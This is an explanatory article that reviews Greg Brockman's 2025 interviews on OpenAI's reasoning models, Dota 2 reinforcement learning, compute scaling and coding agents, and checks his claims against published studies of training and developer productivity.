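# Greg Brockman's 2025 interviews on GPT-5, agents and OpenAI's research

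## Brockman and the interviews he gave in 2025

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He grew up in North Dakota, left Harvard for MIT, and left MIT in 2010 to join Stripe, a payments company that then had about three people. He was Stripe's first engineer and later its chief technology officer. In 2015 he left to start OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, and he was its chief technology officer before he became president. He discussed this career in Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and recalled running a weekly reading group at Stripe on the long-term future of AI. So his interest in safety dates back to his time at Stripe, but his work at OpenAI has been engineering. He worked on a bot for the video game Dota 2 and on the first commercial interface to GPT-3, and in 2025 he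 was supporting the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When he explains how a model learns, he is usually describing work he took part in, whereas the safety measures he explains are mostly other people's work.

### The five interviews

Between June and October 2025 Brockman gave five long interviews, mostly to technical audiences. The first took place on stage at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco on 3 June, a date given by Ivers, an attendee, in *Two Interviews with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The organiser, AI Engineer (2025), says about 3,000 founders, AI executives and engineers attended the conference. Shawn Wang, who writes and podcasts as swyx, conducted the interview, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sent in two questions by video. *#define AI Engineer* (Brockman, swyx and Huang, 2025) covered Brockman's years at Stripe (which grew from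 four people to 250 while he was there), the friction between engineers and researchers, and the problem of training agents whose attempts at a task last for days.

*OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the scaling hypothesis* came out on 18 June 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a show where John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe and former colleague of Brockman's, talks to founders over a drink. He and Brockman discussed scaling, products, energy, and when AI would make its own discoveries.

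The fullest interview on training methods is Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, a 68-minute episode from 15 August. The hosts, swyx again and Alessio Fanelli, make their podcast for engineers who build with AI. On 15 September, Brockman and Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, discussed coding agents with host Andrew Mayne in *The future of coding with AI* (2025), an episode of the company's own OpenAI Podcast. The last interview, about OpenAI's products and where AI was heading, came out on 8 October on the YouTube channel of Matthew Berman, who covers AI for a general audience.

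None of these settings was hostile. One host was a former colleague, another ran the conference where Brockman was a star guest, and one show belonged to his employer. Collison pressed him a little, but the hosts left most of his factual claims unchallenged, which is a reason to check them against any available documents.

The first three interviews have full transcripts, but their quality varies. The one from Cheeky Pint is clean and names each speaker. The World's Fair transcript has timestamps but no speaker names, and it sits below a written summary that is not in Brockman's words. The transcript in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* is machine-generated and has many errors. It renders the Riemann hypothesis as the "rematter hypothesis" and psychohistory (the science of predicting societies in Isaac Asimov's novels) as "cycle history". It also mislabels some speakers.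 In an exchange about prices, it attributes to Brockman both an estimate that they fall tenfold a year and the reply that they fall faster, though the reply almost certainly came from an interviewer. Numbers and short interjections from that interview therefore need some care.

### What OpenAI had just released

The Latent Space interview followed two large releases by about a week. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Brockman said people had downloaded them millions of times within days. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that chooses between them for each question.

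GPT-5 got a cool reception at first. A month later, swyx wrote in Latent Space that people had reacted to headlines and botched charts without using the model for real work, and that opinion improved once they did. He was not neutral, since he had tried the model early and appeared in a launch video about it for developers. Some of the complaints also had merit. OpenAI had built the router so that users wouldn't have to choose among confusingly named models, and Brockman conceded that the company was "not quite there yet" on that goal.

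On 15 September, the day of the OpenAI Podcast episode, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its coding agent. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, it scored 74.5% on the full 500 tasks, against 74.9% for GPT-5 on a subset of 477. The scores are nearly equal, so the benchmark does not explain why programmers came to like OpenAI's models that autumn. In swyx's view, the causes were better tools around the model and its improved ability to adjust how long it worked, from answering at once to working for hours.

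### The terms he uses

Brockman takes a handful of technical terms for granted. *Pretraining* is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. From enough sentences about France, for example, it learns that "Paris" is a likely word after "the capital of France is". *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn that predictor into a model that follows instructions and behaves as its makers intend. One early step for GPT-4, Brockman told Latent Space, used a set of queries, each paired with the reply the model should give. (The team then typed a second question after the first and found that the model could hold a conversation, which nobody had trained it to do.)

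In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a maths problem, the score might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had a lot of this training and works through a problem at length before it answers. To work out whether 391 is prime, it might try dividing by 7, 11, 13 and 17 in turn and find that 17 × 23 = 391.

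An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. For example, it might open a code repository, find a bug, edit the file and run the tests again. The *harness* is the software around the model that lets it use tools. When the model writes the command to run the tests, the harness runs it and returns the result. *Compute* is the amount of computation available for training or running models. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training OpenAI's final Dota 2 system took about 770 petaflop/s-days.

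### The Dota 2 project

Brockman cites Dota 2 whenever he argues that reinforcement learning produces reliable behaviour, or that more compute keeps improving results. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their system made about 20,000 decisions per match, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

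Brockman told Latent Space that the original plan was to invent new reinforcement learning algorithms, because everyone in the field believed the existing ones did not scale. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who led the machine-learning side, asked whether anyone had tested this, and nobody really had. So they took a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), as the baseline to beat. PPO compares how well each action turned out with the network's prediction, then makes the better-than-expected actions more likely, while limiting how much the network can change in one update.

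As Brockman told it on Cheeky Pint, the Dota team began with 16 processor cores on a desktop computer and went to 32. Every week he came back to the office to find that they had doubled the cores again and that performance had doubled too. The team planned to keep scaling until it stopped helping, then start on the interesting research. He says they never reached that point. The apparent limits were mostly bugs, and the engineering needed to keep scaling turned out to be the interesting part. He also says the team noticed scaling at work in Dota and followed it, and that OpenAI had not set out to prove the scaling hypothesis, roughly the claim that the same methods keep improving with more compute. Jonathan Raiman, another member of the team, gave Synced (2018) a compatible account. He said that once the bot was winning one-against-one games, people began to say that the same algorithm might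 manage the full game with enough computers.

The weekly doubling of performance is harder to accept as a measurement. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), posted the month the bot played its first public matches, attributed the improvement to new features and better algorithms as well as to scale. Two years later, Berner and colleagues measured how much training sped up when they used larger batches, meaning more game experience in each update. They had hoped that twice the compute would reach a given skill level in half the time. Instead, eight times the batch size sped up training about 2.5 times, or roughly 1.4 times per doubling. They tested only the early part of training and suspected that larger batches help more later on. More compute clearly helped, but by less than Brockman's story implies.

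Brockman also took a management lesson from the project. At first he set dates for beating particular players, and the team missed the first one. He concluded that a research team cannot schedule results, only work such as running certain experiments or adding a feature by a certain day.

In August 2017, the bot played professionals one-on-one at The International, the game's main tournament. Brockman told Collison that it won 3–0, 3–0 and 2–1 on the first day, and that its one loss came from an item it had never encountered in training. The team worked until 4 am to add the item and restart the training run. On Wednesday, a semi-professional tester said the new bot was broken because it kept taking needless damage early on, but when he tried to kill it, he lost. The bot had learned to bait its opponent. Its opening was still bad, so the team combined two bots, and Brockman calls the result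 "undefeatable".

Most of this agrees with the timeline that OpenAI published at the time. The loss was to a player called Pajkatt, who had bought a magic wand unusually early. The team combined two bots, with Monday's bot playing the first wave of each game and the new bot playing the rest. They finished twenty minutes before a match with Arteezy, a leading professional, who lost 10–0. The next day Sumail, the top one-against-one player, won two of three games against this combined bot. The version that beat him 6–0 had trained for longer. Visitors to the event then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of exploit. One was to lead a growing crowd of computer-controlled units around the map until the bot's tower fell.

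On Latent Space, swyx asked whether GPT-5's router came from the same idea as the Dota system. Brockman said it did to some extent, because both used two models with different strengths and a rule for choosing between them. The Dota rule was easy to write because it depended on the stage of the game. He thought a single model that does the right thing would be preferable in many ways, but that the evidence of recent years favoured collections of models.

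Brockman describes the Dota work as "all reinforcement learning", starting from a random network with no human demonstrations. He is right about where the skill came from. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which announced the one-against-one bot, also describes learning from scratch through self-play, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself. But people still designed a fair amount of the training. They chose which sets of items the 2017 bot could buy and rewarded it for things like health as well as for winning. For the full game, OpenAI first planned to start by copying humans and had collected 5.8 million expert matches to do so, but the system that eventually won learned by self-play.

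That system, OpenAI Five, trained from June 2018 to April 2019, still with PPO. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none, in a reduced version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though that figure counts 3,140 games that people abandoned. Berner and colleagues also varied how far ahead the system weighed future rewards. They measured this with the horizon H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the discount applied to rewards at each step. Their base setting, γ = 0.9993, gives a horizon of about three minutes. Lengthening it to between six and twelve minutes made a skilled agent play better, though the gains diminished. This is decent support for Brockman's view that such algorithms can cope with long, messy tasks, at least in a game that a computer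 can replay endlessly.

Brockman told Latent Space that Dota was "like a 300 million parameter neural net", the size of an insect brain. The network had about 159 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, which was about how much a small network can do.

Over ten months the team altered the network or the game more than twenty times without restarting the training, a technique they called surgery, and the run eventually levelled off. Berner and colleagues then trained a second network from scratch on the finished set-up. It used about a fifth of the compute and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Because a clean restart got past the first run's limit, the result fits Brockman's remark that most walls are fixable engineering problems better than it fits the simpler lesson that the team should keep doubling the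 cores every week.

Brockman leaves out another finding from the same experiments. Training on game data that was only a few minutes out of date slowed learning badly, and using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The team concluded that early in training, data quality mattered even more than the amount of compute.

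## How Brockman says reasoning models learn, and why he wants more compute

GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, roughly half a year before OpenAI released it. Brockman told Latent Space that a group of researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then met to discuss why it was not AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work). They found this surprisingly hard to answer. The model could respond to any question, but it made mistakes and sometimes went badly off course, so they decided that it lacked reliability. The remedy was to let the model try out its ideas and get feedback through reinforcement learning, as in the Dota 2 project. In the World's Fair interview, Brockman compared GPT-4 to someone who had read all the books but had only watched the world through a pane of glass.

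Nobody at the meeting knew how to do this with a language model. Brockman says they had about ten ideas, and most failed but one worked. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024, about two years after GPT-4 finished training.

### The training loop

Brockman describes a version of reinforcement learning in which people write a small number of tasks, each with a way to check the result, and the model attempts each task up to 10,000 times. The model trains on the scored attempts, then repeats the process.

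Suppose people write 10 tasks, the model makes 10,000 rollouts of each, and 0.1% of them succeed. That makes 100,000 rollouts with about 100 successes, or ten per task. Many current algorithms compare each rollout's score with the average for its task. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.001, so each success counts for +0.999 and each failure for −0.001. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards each task's ten successes and very slightly away from each failure. If each task takes a person an hour to write and each rollout is 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, people have done ten hours of work and the model has written a billion tokens.

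The number of attempts matters because successes are rare. At a 0.1% success rate, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including at least one success. If they all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99%.

Brockman contrasts this with pretraining, where he says ten examples are useless and a model needs hundreds of thousands to learn even a small behaviour. The contrast is a bit misleading, since the model in the example above also learned from 100,000 pieces of text. Reinforcement learning saves human work rather than examples, because the model writes the examples itself. On Cheeky Pint he called reinforcement learning "a data production mechanism", which seems like a better description.

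Ten tasks is also far fewer than researchers use in published work. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on about 53,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at a problem each time it came up. Brockman told Latent Space that getting the tasks takes a great deal of human thought and time. The loop also needs a reliable way to score attempts. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI started with maths and programming problems because they have "a perfect verifier". It has since moved towards open-ended tasks by having AI grade the results against a rubric, but he said something like a poem is much harder to grade.

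### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model that learns only from its own successes may just get better at finding answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore measures how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

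The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in maths, coding and visual reasoning. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

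This result fits what Brockman says the researchers at the GPT-4 meeting wanted, which was reliability, because pass@1 measures that. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that the same loop will lead models to ideas nobody has had. But the training in these experiments was small by the standards of the leading labs. Yue and colleagues used 8 attempts per problem in their own runs. Raising that to 32 slightly improved results at large k, but the base model still did better, and they left open whether much more training would change the outcome. Khatri and colleagues cite one study, ProRL, in which a longer run on a small model found strategies beyond the base model's.

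Work from 2026 has made the disagreement more precise. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are where it most needs new ways of reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum, meaning a planned order of tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already do until it can chain them together.

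If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 90% per step, it will solve the long one about 4% of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but it can now solve a problem that in practice it could not solve before. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two sides. By the end of 2026, AI systems had also proved theorems that no person had. That makes it hard to read the result from Yue and colleagues as a fixed limit, although it is unclear how much of that success came from reinforcement learning.

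### Is compute always the bottleneck?

On Latent Space, Alessio Fanelli asked Brockman whether the bottleneck was the people who write tasks or the efficiency of the algorithms. Brockman said it is always compute, and that OpenAI would find a use for however much it got. In June, he had declined when swyx asked him to rank compute, data, algorithms, power and money. He said then that basic research was back and that algorithms were "almost a long pole", meaning one of the things most likely to hold up the rest.

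The two answers are compatible if researchers are always short of compute and their algorithms determine how much they get out of it. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, support roughly this view. They found that performance R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best recipe, B was about 2, so doubling compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% of the possible gain to 80%, and doubling it again takes it to 94%. After that, there's little left to gain without changing something else.

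The ceiling depends on the method. On a standard recipe, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it, and some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. A larger model had a much higher ceiling too, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curves were still quite predictable. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely forecast its results at 100,000, which gives a lab some basis for paying for the longer run.

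It is unclear how far such forecasts extend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs stop well short of the plateau, so a simpler rule fits them well: each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Its predictions held up to about twice the compute in maths but were less reliable in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) disputes that such laws exist for arbitrary tasks. Brockman's confidence that more compute will keep helping therefore rests partly on OpenAI's experience of finding a new method whenever an old one levels off.

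In 2025, labs still had a lot of room to increase the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its own reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. After two tenfold increases from R1-Zero's level, reinforcement learning would use more compute than pretraining, so it could not remain a low-compute way to improve models for long.

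Brockman doesn't think reinforcement learning makes pretraining less important. He told Kantrowitz that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes while it practises, which makes every later stage easier. In the example with 10 tasks, a model that succeeded 1% of the time would produce the same 100 successes from 10,000 rollouts instead of 100,000. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports him, at least for small models. Models that had learned to predict text better also tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between prediction error and score of −0.93 to −0.99.

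Brockman also argues that a company pays for training once and can then run the model any number of times. He was president of a company raising huge sums for data centres, so he had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI does seem to have been short of compute. In 2026 he told Kantrowitz that it would not have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI had already dropped video generation as a product.

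### Falling prices and the router

This shortage persisted while AI got much cheaper. Brockman guessed on Latent Space that OpenAI had cut its prices about tenfold each year, and he agreed with an interviewer that the true rate was probably faster. swyx said the price of the same level of intelligence had fallen 1,000-fold since GPT-4, or about 16-fold a year over two and a half years.

A lower price for the same ability does not necessarily lower the bill, since reasoning models can use more than ten times as many tokens to answer a question. People also buy more when prices fall. Brockman said that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by about 80% and that revenue from it held steady or rose, which would require at least five times as much use. He added that further large cuts wouldn't increase use at that point, because OpenAI had no spare compute.

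GPT-5's router was partly a way to use compute more carefully. Ideally, a single model would use little compute on easy questions and much more on hard ones. Brockman said OpenAI hadn't worked out how to build this "adaptive compute" into a model's architecture, but that routing between two models was an easy way to get a similar effect. The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether it needs tools, whether the user has asked for careful thought, and whether they have reached their usage limit. If the reasoning model costs ten times as much per question, sending 80% of questions to the fast model cuts the average cost by 72%. But a hard question sent to the fast model may get a poor answer.

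In both June and August, Brockman called the collection of models he expected a "menagerie". The models would differ in cost, and some would call on others. He imagined, for example, a small model on a phone that passes harder questions to a large one in a data centre. This view has held up less well than his others. GPT-5-Codex adjusted its own working time and did not use the router. By 2026 Brockman was telling Kantrowitz that speech, images and text were "all one model" with slight adjustments. OpenAI still sells models of different sizes, so the menagerie still exists, but he was emphasising unification much more.

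### How far skills transfer

In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brockman told Latent Space that the same models then reached a gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, without training specifically for it. The core team for the mathematics contest was three people, and the informatics entry was a side project. Brockman concluded that learning to solve hard problems is "a very transferable skill".

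There is no outside check on this claim, and it is weaker than it may sound. Brockman says in the same interview that OpenAI had already trained o3 on tasks that made it very good at competitive programming, so its later models had probably practised similar problems. The two contests are also alike, since both set self-contained problems with answers that a judge can mark. Brockman's account of ordinary programming also weakens the claim. He says skill at contests did not prepare OpenAI's models well for real code repositories, with their local state and mismatched library versions, so the company collected feedback from people using the models and trained on that.

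Brockman accepts that there are limits to how well a model's skills transfer to new fields. He said a model that has never run a physics experiment or mixed chemicals probably won't be "magically good" at it. The training method seems to transfer more easily than the skills. During a sabbatical at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, he worked on a 40-billion-parameter network that learned from DNA one letter at a time, and he found that the techniques were the same as for language. He compared the results to GPT-1 or perhaps GPT-2, which were much less capable than the language models available by then.

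### Waiting for the real world

swyx suggested that waiting for real-world experiments limits reinforcement learning, because they can't run faster than real time as simulations can. Brockman agreed that this was "a pretty fundamental barrier", but pointed out that OpenAI can run many copies of a model at once. That allows more experiments but doesn't shorten each one. If a cell culture takes three days and a project needs 50 rounds, each planned from the results of the last, one copy needs 150 days. A thousand copies could run a thousand cultures in every round, and might need fewer rounds because they would learn more from each, but every round would still take three days.

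Training has the same problem. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues updated the model about 7,400 times. If every attempt took a day and each update had to wait for a fresh batch of attempts, the run would take 20 years, however many attempts ran in parallel. Engineers can shorten this by continuing to update the model while attempts are still running. In these experiments, letting training get up to eight updates ahead of the attempts worked best. At eight updates a day, the run would still take two and a half years. Getting further ahead would mean learning from older data, which badly slowed the Dota system's training.

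Brockman wants models to think much more before each action in the real world, so that each slow result is more useful. He also wants to save the state of long rollouts so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out days of work. In June he said that saving the state is easy for the model itself but may be impossible for a tool it is using. Physical equipment adds its own delays. OpenAI's robot hand could run for about 20 hours before a tendon broke, and the company's robotics team eventually moved to the work that became GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where it could go much faster.

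### Learning during use

In the loop Brockman describes, a model learns in rounds, and users get the improvements only when OpenAI releases the updated model. The model does not get better at someone's job by doing it for a month. Brockman told Latent Space in August 2025 that the next step was a model that learns as it goes, and that OpenAI was "not quite doing that yet". He wasn't sure people learn this way either, since some of their long-term learning seems to happen during sleep.

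A year later, much of the progress had come from a simpler method, in which an agent writes notes to a file as it works and the harness puts them in front of the model at the start of the next session. If the agent finds out on Monday that a project's tests only run with a certain setting, it can read that on Tuesday, although its parameters haven't changed. In September 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that this "goes unreasonably far". He said that two years earlier, people at OpenAI would have expected to need models that could take in extremely long texts at once. He now regards whether memory is stored in the parameters or in a file as a detail, provided the system adapts to the person using it.

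That may be too relaxed. A note can record a fact or a procedure, but it is hard to see how it could hold the skill a model picks up from 10,000 attempts. Written guidance can also go out of date. OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 writing instructions that showed its models the right way to do things at the company. Brockman said some of these now made Astra, OpenAI's newest model, perform worse, because it could find better approaches by itself.

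## From coding agents to automated research

### One coworker in many places

At the start of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an agentic software engineer by the end of the year. Brockman compared it to a coworker who is a great programmer. People sometimes want to message that coworker and get finished work back later, and sometimes want them to sit beside them, look at the screen and take over the keyboard. He told Latent Space that the same agent should do both and keep one memory across all of it, unlike a junior programmer who forgets every morning how to log in to the server. He thought the model should be able to request permission to run commands on a laptop or in the cloud, with the user controlling what it may do, and that it was a mistake to ask which of the two the agent "lives" on.

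He also pointed out where the comparison with a coworker fails. Most people would resign if a manager inspected every command they typed, but a model won't, so the software can let users check as much as they like.

In the World's Fair interview with Brockman and colleagues, he imagined a user running 100, then 1,000, and eventually 100,000 agents, which would keep working in the cloud while the user slept. He expected "vibe coding", in which a person builds software by chatting with a model, to keep growing, but thought autonomous agents would overtake it. That August, he himself split work into self-contained pieces and ran several agents at once. He gave them tasks that nothing else depended on while he worked on something hard, so if an agent failed, he had not wasted time waiting for it.

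Brockman was most interested in using agents to update old software. On Cheeky Pint he suggested that the "killer enterprise feature" might be refactoring, which means reorganising or rewriting code without changing what it does. He argued that moving a company's systems off COBOL, a language from 1959, takes little deep thought per line but a huge amount of mechanical work.

By April 2026 Brockman was putting more emphasis on the responsibility of the person managing the agents. Kantrowitz asked about Brockman's remark that running a huge fleet of agents can make people feel they are losing their pulse on the problem. Brockman replied that he hadn't meant this was desirable. He said that if an agent breaks someone's website, the person who sent it is responsible, so users should stop checking details only once they have good reason to trust the system with them.

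### Arranging code for agents

Brockman advised writing code in small modules, each with a clear purpose, good documentation and fast tests. People should design how the modules connect and leave their internal details to the model. He also suggested allowing only modules built this way to depend on them, so that the whole system ends up suited to agents.

He reasoned that existing code suits the strengths of the people who wrote it. An experienced programmer can remember how distant parts of a system affect each other, and so can work despite missing documentation and limited tests. The models of mid-2025 could work with a wider range of languages and libraries than any one person, but they were worse at connecting deep ideas. A small module puts most of what the model needs in one place, and the model can use tests to check whether a change worked.

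Test speed matters because agents run tests much more often than people do. Brockman guessed 100 or 1,000 times as often. An agent that runs a ten-minute set of tests 100 times waits almost 17 hours, and cutting the set to ten seconds reduces the wait to about 17 minutes. He admitted that all this sounds like ordinary good engineering. He also warned against adapting too closely to current models, since their weaknesses could shrink a lot in six months.

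An OpenAI team later followed the advice almost to its limit. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers started an empty repository in late August 2025, with a rule against writing code by hand. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

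They achieved this by being much stricter than Brockman had suggested. Within each area of the product, code could depend on other code in only one direction through a fixed series of layers, and automatic checks rejected anything else. Their error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, but the file took up room the agent needed for the task and quickly went out of date. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to longer documents worked better. Such files have become common. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public ones named AGENTS.md on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

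The experiment went slowly at first, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they automated the cleanup too. Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including bad ones. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years, and warns against assuming that the results carry over to projects without similar investment. Since the team began with no old code, the experiment doesn't show how well agents handle the legacy systems that interested Brockman most.

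### How much code the agents write

In June 2025, Brockman said he thought Codex was writing a "low double digit" percentage of OpenAI's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) entirely by itself, though he didn't know the latest numbers. He also said that about 24,000 Codex pull requests had been merged in public GitHub repositories in roughly the previous day. That figure covers the work of outside users and, on its own, doesn't indicate what share of public code Codex was writing.

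The agents were also working longer. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of the team described a 2025 version that worked alone for up to 30 minutes. In September, Thibault Sottiaux said that OpenAI had seen GPT-5-Codex work for up to seven hours on very complex refactoring. That figure is a maximum, not a measure of a typical run. By February 2026, Lopopolo's team regularly saw single runs of more than six hours.

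In April 2026 Brockman gave two versions of a more dramatic statistic. He told Kantrowitz that models released around December 2025 had gone from being able to do about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. At a Sequoia event later that month, in *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that coding agents had gone from writing 20% of "your code" to 80%. The first claim describes what models can do, and the second describes what people use them for. Both seem to be his impressions of programmers in general, so they shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI's low double-digit share from the previous June.

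The evidence about OpenAI itself is vaguer but supports the same conclusion. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in spring 2026 that the company used Codex for most of its actual coding, according to a transcript published by Chiang in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. Asked about this in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* in 2026, Brockman said "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI.

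### Ten times easier, a hundred times more

Brockman told Latent Space that OpenAI was so short of software that tools making the work "10x easier" would let it do "100x more things". He probably didn't mean this as a precise ratio, but taken literally, it implies ten times as much total effort. If each task takes a tenth of the effort, the same people working the same hours can do only ten times as much. He did say that OpenAI wanted to hire more people as a result, so the claim is coherent, but it requires demand for software to rise very sharply as the effort needed to produce it falls.

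*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sought a much smaller gain. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without a usage limit. The data cover 802 developers, of whom 564 were active for at least three months. Among these 564, those active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, which removes company-wide trends, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger.

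Checking the code became the hard part. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code was worth. Brockman had already told Collison in June 2025 that vibe coding had taken over much of the fun part and left people with review and deployment. By September, OpenAI had found that review was slowing its own teams down and had built a Codex tool to help.

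The study also gives little support to his hopes about old software. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so it's unclear whether age itself was the problem. Counting pull requests also may not capture the value of one large migration.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked coding work through to software releases and app use, with data on more than 100,000 developers. After developers had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that others can use) by 30%. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold. More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces,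 but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that someone still has to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that one stage of production gives equal weight to code X and human effort H, and both start at 1. Its output is

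Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI makes ten times as much code available and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. For a much larger gain, AI must also take over some of the human effort, which is roughly what happened when Lopopolo's team let agents review each other's pull requests.

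These studies don't quite test what Brockman said. Demirer and colleagues leave out software that companies build for their own use, and clearing up old code at OpenAI would not count as a release. Measurement is also getting harder. METR (2026), a research group that runs trials of AI tools, found that developers were choosing tasks for its study in a way that skewed the results, partly because they disliked working without AI. If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will understate AI's benefits. Still, the measured gains in finished work are far below tenfold, let alone a hundredfold, and more code alone seems unlikely to produce gains that large.

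### From agents to innovators

OpenAI gave coding priority partly because faster programming would speed up the company's other work, including its research. On Cheeky Pint, Brockman described OpenAI's five levels of progress towards AGI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. In June 2025 he put the field "somewhere in level three", so the next step was innovators, meaning AI that makes discoveries.

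Brockman thought the first signs of level four were already visible. Laboratory scientists had described an experimental set-up to o3 and asked for hypotheses. It gave them five, and when they tested them all, one worked. He said the result could have gone into a mid-tier journal, and compared it to the work of a third- or fourth-year PhD student. He named no laboratory, field or paper, so this is hard to assess. One success in five would be excellent for a difficult problem but poor for a routine one, and the scientists still had to run every experiment. He also said GPT-5 had re-derived an insight that had taken a physicist months. That shows real ability, although the physicist already knew the answer and could recognise it.

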